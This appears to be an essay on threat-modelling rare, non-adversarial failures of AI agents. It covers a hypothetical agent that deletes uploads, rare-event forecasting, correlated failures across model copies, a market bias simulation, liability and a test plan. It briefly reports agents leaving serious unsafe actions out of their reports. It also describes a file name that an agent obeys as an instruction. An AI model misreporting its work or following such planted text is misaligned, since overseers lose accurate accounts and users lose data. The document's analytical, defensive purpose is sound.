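The log always contains a harmless warning, written for human programmers, that a cache may be out of date and that clearing the data folder can help. For most customers, the folder holds only temporary copies, but for one in ten it also holds files that the public uploaded. The software has started normally, so the right action is to leave the folder alone. Suppose the agent is slightly more likely to clear it when the warning happens to be the last line of the log.

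| Entry | For this agent |
|---|---|
| Source of variation | The servers start at the same time and write to one log, so the order of the lines varies |
| Trigger | The cache warning comes last |
| Exposure | 5% of 10,000 deployments a day |
| Chance of failure given the trigger | 0.2 percentage points higher than when the warning comes earlier |
| Consequence | No lasting harm for 90% of customers, lost uploads for the other 10% |
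| Correlation across agents | Low on ordinary days, because each log has its own random order |
| Chance of detection | In 80% of cases that matter, staff notice within a day, while they can still restore the files |

The trigger appears in 500 deployments a day and causes one extra deletion. One deletion in ten removes uploads, and staff miss a fifth of those:

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 permanent losses a day

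or about seven a year. ISO would have the company set an *acceptance criterion*, such as a maximum number of incidents in a given period. If the company decides that one loss a year is acceptable, it has to change at least one of these numbers. Sorting the log so that the warning never comes last would reduce exposure to zero, but only for this trigger. Taking away the agent's permission to clear the folder would also prevent deletions with causes that nobody has thought of.

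Now suppose the cache software's maintainers change the warning's label from "notice" to "error", although the condition it describes is the same. Every customer installs the update on the same day. If all 10,000 deployments now contain the trigger and the agent clears the folder in 5% of them, it deletes 500 folders, 50 of which contain uploads. If staff can restore only ten of these a day, customers permanently lose the other 40, more than they would ordinarily lose in five years.

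The numbers for an ordinary day would have been little help in predicting this. Exposure and the chance of failure changed at once, and the chance of detection mattered less because staff couldn't keep up. A threat model should therefore have one set of numbers for ordinary conditions and another for a change that reaches everyone.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) places software deployment in its second-highest risk tier, where harm is "significant but recoverable". That seems right for a bad release that the agent can undo, but not for the deleted uploads. Its four criteria for rating individual failures are more helpful here: how far the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent acts, and whether anyone could detect the problem beforehand.

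### One failure in 100,000 runs

A test of 1,000 runs would probably miss the failures that matter most. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one run out of 100,000. At a million runs a day, that is about ten failures a day, but a test of 1,000 runs has only a 1% chance of including one.

If 1,000 test runs produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. (At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.) But at a million runs a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day. Testers would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 failure at least once.

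*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion users running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. Whether this matters depends on the consequence, since ten bad stapler purchases a day are trivial compared with ten deleted databases.

### Forecasting failures that tests miss

Developers can sometimes estimate the risk of rare failures before they occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close each test input comes to causing a failure, then predicts how much closer the worst input in a larger sample will come.

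They define an input's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to it. Two inputs may both look safe in a single run, although one causes a failure once in a hundred runs and the other once in a million. The method works as follows:

1. Take a sample of inputs and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
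3. For the ten highest scores, plot the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least that high against the score itself, and fit a straight line with slope *a* and intercept *b*.
4. Extend the line to predict the highest scores in a larger sample.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches a standard shape called a Gumbel distribution, in which this relationship is approximately linear. If *Q*(*n*) is the score that only one input in *n* reaches, then

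log(1/*n*) = *a* *Q*(*n*) + *b*

so *Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. The slope *a* is negative, so the score rises by the same amount each time *n* grows tenfold. The predicted probability is then exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))).

Suppose, for example, that developers test 1,000 versions of a log. One version in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of making the agent delete the folder, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. For simplicity, the line passes through only these two points.

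| One version in | Has at least this chance of causing a deletion | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

The worst log in the test caused a deletion in 1% of runs. The worst of a million logs would cause one in about 25% of runs, according to the forecast.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were, and some forecasts were wrong enough to bring the average error to about a factor of 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

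In one experiment with no adversary, researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it to choose between two actions, one of which might, for example, increase its own power. They used an initial sample of the instructions to forecast the highest probability of a bad choice. Their forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts are most needed on questions where no instructions in the initial sample made the bad choice more likely than not, but the advantage was smaller there, with errors of 14 and 18 points. These were artificial multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to agents at work.

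The method assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in deployment. That assumption is safer without an attacker, because an attacker could change tactics in response to the model. But the relabelled cache warning would also break it, since no log in the original sample contained that warning. Jones and colleagues tested the method only on deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 logs to a million is at that limit, and a year at a million runs a day is far beyond it.

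The method also needs good estimates of small probabilities, which take many runs of an agent to measure directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model that fails more often, sample its answers, and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If 10% of the unsafe model's answers are failures and their average weight is 1/10,000, the original model's failure rate is one in 100,000. This is the rate for a single input, so developers would still need something like the method of Jones and colleagues to predict which inputs the model will receive.

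### When many copies fail together

If failures average ten a day and are independent, the daily number will usually be between 4 and 16, and a company can employ enough people to deal with them. If they instead come from a shared trigger that appears on one day in 1,000 and makes 1% of that day's million runs fail, the average is still ten a day, but there are no failures for years and then 10,000 at once.

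For *N* runs with failure rate *p* and a correlation of ρ between any two runs, the variance of the number of failures is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

With a million independent runs, the standard deviation is about 3. In the example with the shared trigger, it is about 316, although the correlation between any two runs is only 0.01. Someone who compared pairs of agents would probably conclude that their failures were unrelated.

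Researchers have studied this problem as *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same system. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the central argument that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation yet leave society worse off, because the errors coincide. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors become perfectly correlated when institutions all use the same model. That is plausible for a program that always gives the same answer to the same applicant, but too strong for agents, which vary from run to run and see different environments. Agents generally fail together only when they share both a weakness and a trigger.

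Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that any such result depends on what one would expect from independent models. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. But if neither model misses any of the easy half of the questions, and each misses 40% of the hard half at random, both will be wrong on 8%, only because some questions are harder than others.

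This matters for deciding whether the developers' choices caused the agreement, but less for estimating damage. A hosting company has to reverse the same 50 deletions whether the agents shared a quirk or the log was hard to read.

Correlation also weakens checks by other agents. If an agent makes a serious error in one run in 1,000 and a reviewer misses one error in ten, one run in 10,000 ends in an undetected error. But if the reviewer is a copy with the same blind spot, it may miss nearly all of those errors.

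### A market with one shared bias

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulates what a shared position bias could do to shoppers. A platform ranks six products, their sellers write descriptions and can pay for better positions, and one shopping agent buys for everyone. The agent gives each product the score

*U* = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + *B*

where *B* adds up bonuses for the product's position, badges and sales language. The agent is more likely to choose products with higher scores. The platform and the sellers begin with no knowledge of the agent's biases and learn by trial and error which strategies earn the most.

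After 20,000 rounds, shoppers' average benefit (the quality of the product minus its price) was 37.1% lower than with honest sellers and a ranking by quality. When position was the agent's only bias, the loss was 29.4%. Whether the sellers' efforts did harm depended on the platform's ranking. When the sellers learned but the platform kept ranking by quality, shoppers did 9.6% better, because the sellers of better products earned more per sale and could invest more in their descriptions.

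The simulation used no language model, and Affonso set the sizes of the biases based on earlier studies. First place adds 1.30 points in total, while quality and price together separate the best product from the worst by only about 0.05 points under the paper's own prices and weights. Affonso says the dominance of position emerged from the simulation rather than being assumed, but these numbers made it almost inevitable.

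The numbers are also hard to defend as an average over models. Affonso cites Allouah and colleagues' finding that Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the page 77% of the time, and describes the other models as similar. But the coefficient Allouah and colleagues fitted for Gemini 2.5 Flash implies only about 59%. Their agents also responded strongly to price when it was the only difference, which is hard to reconcile with giving price so small a role. The simulation shows how a shared bias *could* concentrate harm, but 37.1% is not an estimate of what shoppers lose.

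### Are undirected errors small, noticed and reversible?

Accidents may not deserve this much attention. Nobody is trying to make them worse, so most will be small. Users will notice the bad ones and reverse them, and developers will fix the cause. Shah and colleagues give a version of this argument for leaving mistakes out of their safety plan. They think ordinary practices such as testing have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well for AI mistakes.

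They use "severe harm" to mean harm to humanity as a whole, so they are not dismissing deleted databases. They also recommend four precautions: making AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking that its actions are safe before they take effect, and introducing it in stages.

The argument is convincing for most incidental features. An agent that picks the second-best hotel because of its place in a list does little damage, and the guest can often cancel. But each part of the argument can fail.

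Small errors can add up to a large, though not catastrophic, loss. If a bias makes agents overpay by 50 cents on each of a million purchases a day, users lose $500,000 a day, and none of them has much reason to complain.

People can't reverse damage they don't notice. In the study by Jha and colleagues, agents left about half of their more serious unsafe behaviours out of their final reports, and the laboratory described by Cuadros and Maiga took three days to notice that its registry was damaged. Staff who see a finished task and a positive report may have no reason to check until the backups have expired.

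How easily an error can be reversed also depends on how many others happen at once. The comparison with human error is weakest here, because human institutions are good at absorbing separate mistakes. A tired engineer at one power company doesn't make engineers at other companies tired, but if many companies used copies of one agent, the copies could all misread the same weather bulletin in the same hour. Engineers generally design power grids to survive the loss of any one major component, not the loss of dozens together.

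A catastrophe without an attacker would therefore need several things to coincide: agents that control something vital, a shared weakness, a trigger that reaches many of them, and damage that spreads faster than people can respond. No known incident caused by an incidental feature comes close. Introducing agents in stages would help, because a shared weakness might show up while only a few agents could act on it, but this can't reveal a trigger that hasn't yet appeared.

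### When an accident becomes an attack

The same trigger can be an accident or an attack, depending on the intent of the person who causes it. Suppose the deployment log also records the names of files that the public tried and failed to upload. It is an accident if somebody tries to upload a file called "clear data folder before restart", perhaps a page of notes from work, and the agent follows the name as if it were advice. If a stranger hears about this and tries to upload a file with the same name to get the same result, it is an attack.

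Affonso's market is an intermediate case. The platform learns that one ranking earns more money, but does not know that the ranking works by exploiting a bias. An attack normally requires someone to design or select an input to make a model fail, whereas the platform selects this input only because it increases sales.

Misleading details belong with attacks in a threat model once anyone starts selecting them for their results. A harmful order of lines in an ordinary log is no more common than chance would make it, but when sellers in a market keep whatever descriptions work, the most misleading ones spread because they mislead. Agents then see a description more often the more likely it is to make them fail, so a test based on last year's pages will underestimate the harm.

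Engineers can watch for signs of this change, such as a trigger becoming more common without a technical reason or appearing mostly where someone profits from it. If they see either sign, they should also fill in the security entries, which cover who could control the trigger, what they would gain, and how many attempts they could make. For any trigger that an outsider can produce, such as a file name, filling in these entries in advance is safer. The order in which servers start is a lower priority, because an outsider would have trouble controlling it.

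Publishing a harmless trigger can speed up the change, because the details developers need to protect their agents also help anyone who wants to exploit the trigger. Security researchers often tell the developer about a vulnerability before they tell the public, and the same practice would suit a harmless trigger with serious consequences.

### Who is responsible when nobody meant harm?

Syed and colleagues list harm with "no identifiable liable party" among the ways agents can fail. When nobody intended the harm, it makes more sense to look for a liable party by asking who could have foreseen the failure and who could have prevented it.

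Different people control different entries in the threat model. The model's developer has the most influence over the chance that an agent fails when it meets a trigger, and is best placed to see a bias that affects thousands of customers. A shopping platform controls exposure through its rankings. The company that deploys the agent controls much of the consequence, because it decides what the agent may delete or buy. The programmer who wrote the cache warning for human readers controls its wording, but could hardly have foreseen that an agent would act on it.

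Now that researchers have measured position bias, a platform can less reasonably say that it had no idea its rankings affected agents so strongly. Affonso suggests making platforms liable when their designs make agents easy to exploit, much as manufacturers are responsible for foreseeable misuse. Affonso also argues that competition law would be hard to apply to the simulated market, because enforcement usually requires evidence of coordination and the platform and sellers never coordinate.

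Several parties should probably share the blame, since holding only platforms liable would leave out the developers who could correct the bias and the companies that deploy agents without checking them. Dividing the blame can quickly become complicated. In the PocketOS case, the founder and the hosting provider disagreed about whether the company could have limited the token.

Any division requires records. Bryan and colleagues describe a company whose agent helps decide employees' annual rewards. Some employees sue for discrimination, and the company can't explain the decisions because it never logged how the agent made them. To find out whether an incidental feature misled the agent, investigators need a record of the exact environment it saw, including details that seemed too trivial to keep.

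### A test plan

To test the deployment agent, the hosting company could use a sealed copy of its system, where a deleted folder harms nobody.

1. List the features that vary in real logs, such as the order of lines, the number of harmless warnings, the date format and the servers' names. Ask the people who run the system to confirm that the right action stays the same.
2. Decide which actions count as failures and how many are acceptable.
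3. Run the agent 1,000 times on one unchanged log, and divide the results into 50 batches of 20.
4. Create 200 versions of the log, with every feature set at random and independently of the others. Run each version 20 times.
5. Run the ten worst versions another 200 times each, and use only the new results to estimate their failure rates.
6. Add some logs with a real fault, to check that the agent still acts when it should.

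The 50 identical batches run on the unchanged log measure how much the results vary by chance. Suppose 5% of all runs fail. With 20 runs per version, the failure rates would have a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95/20), or 4.9 percentage points, by chance alone, and the identical batches should vary by about that much. If the standard deviation across the 200 versions is 8 points, the features account for about √(8² − 4.9²), or 6.3 points. If the identical batches also vary by 8 points, there is no evidence that the features affect the failure rate.

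The extra runs in step 5 guard against circular analysis. Even if all 200 versions had a true failure rate of 5%, about three would, by chance, fail in at least 20% of their first 20 runs.

The company should report the average failure rate, the rate for the unchanged log and the rates for the worst versions. If the random versions reflect how often each feature occurs in real logs, the average shows what failure rate to expect in normal use. The rates for the worst versions show how often the agent could fail if one of those versions became common, whether through a software update or because somebody exploited it.

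The plan's 7,000 runs would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs. Forecasting may help find some failures this rare, but the rest will appear only in use. ISO expects carmakers to keep monitoring for such problems after a vehicle goes on sale. The hosting company could do the same by saving each log exactly as the agent read it. When a folder disappears, engineers could then replay that log many times, with its lines in the original order and in other orders, to find out whether the order mattered.
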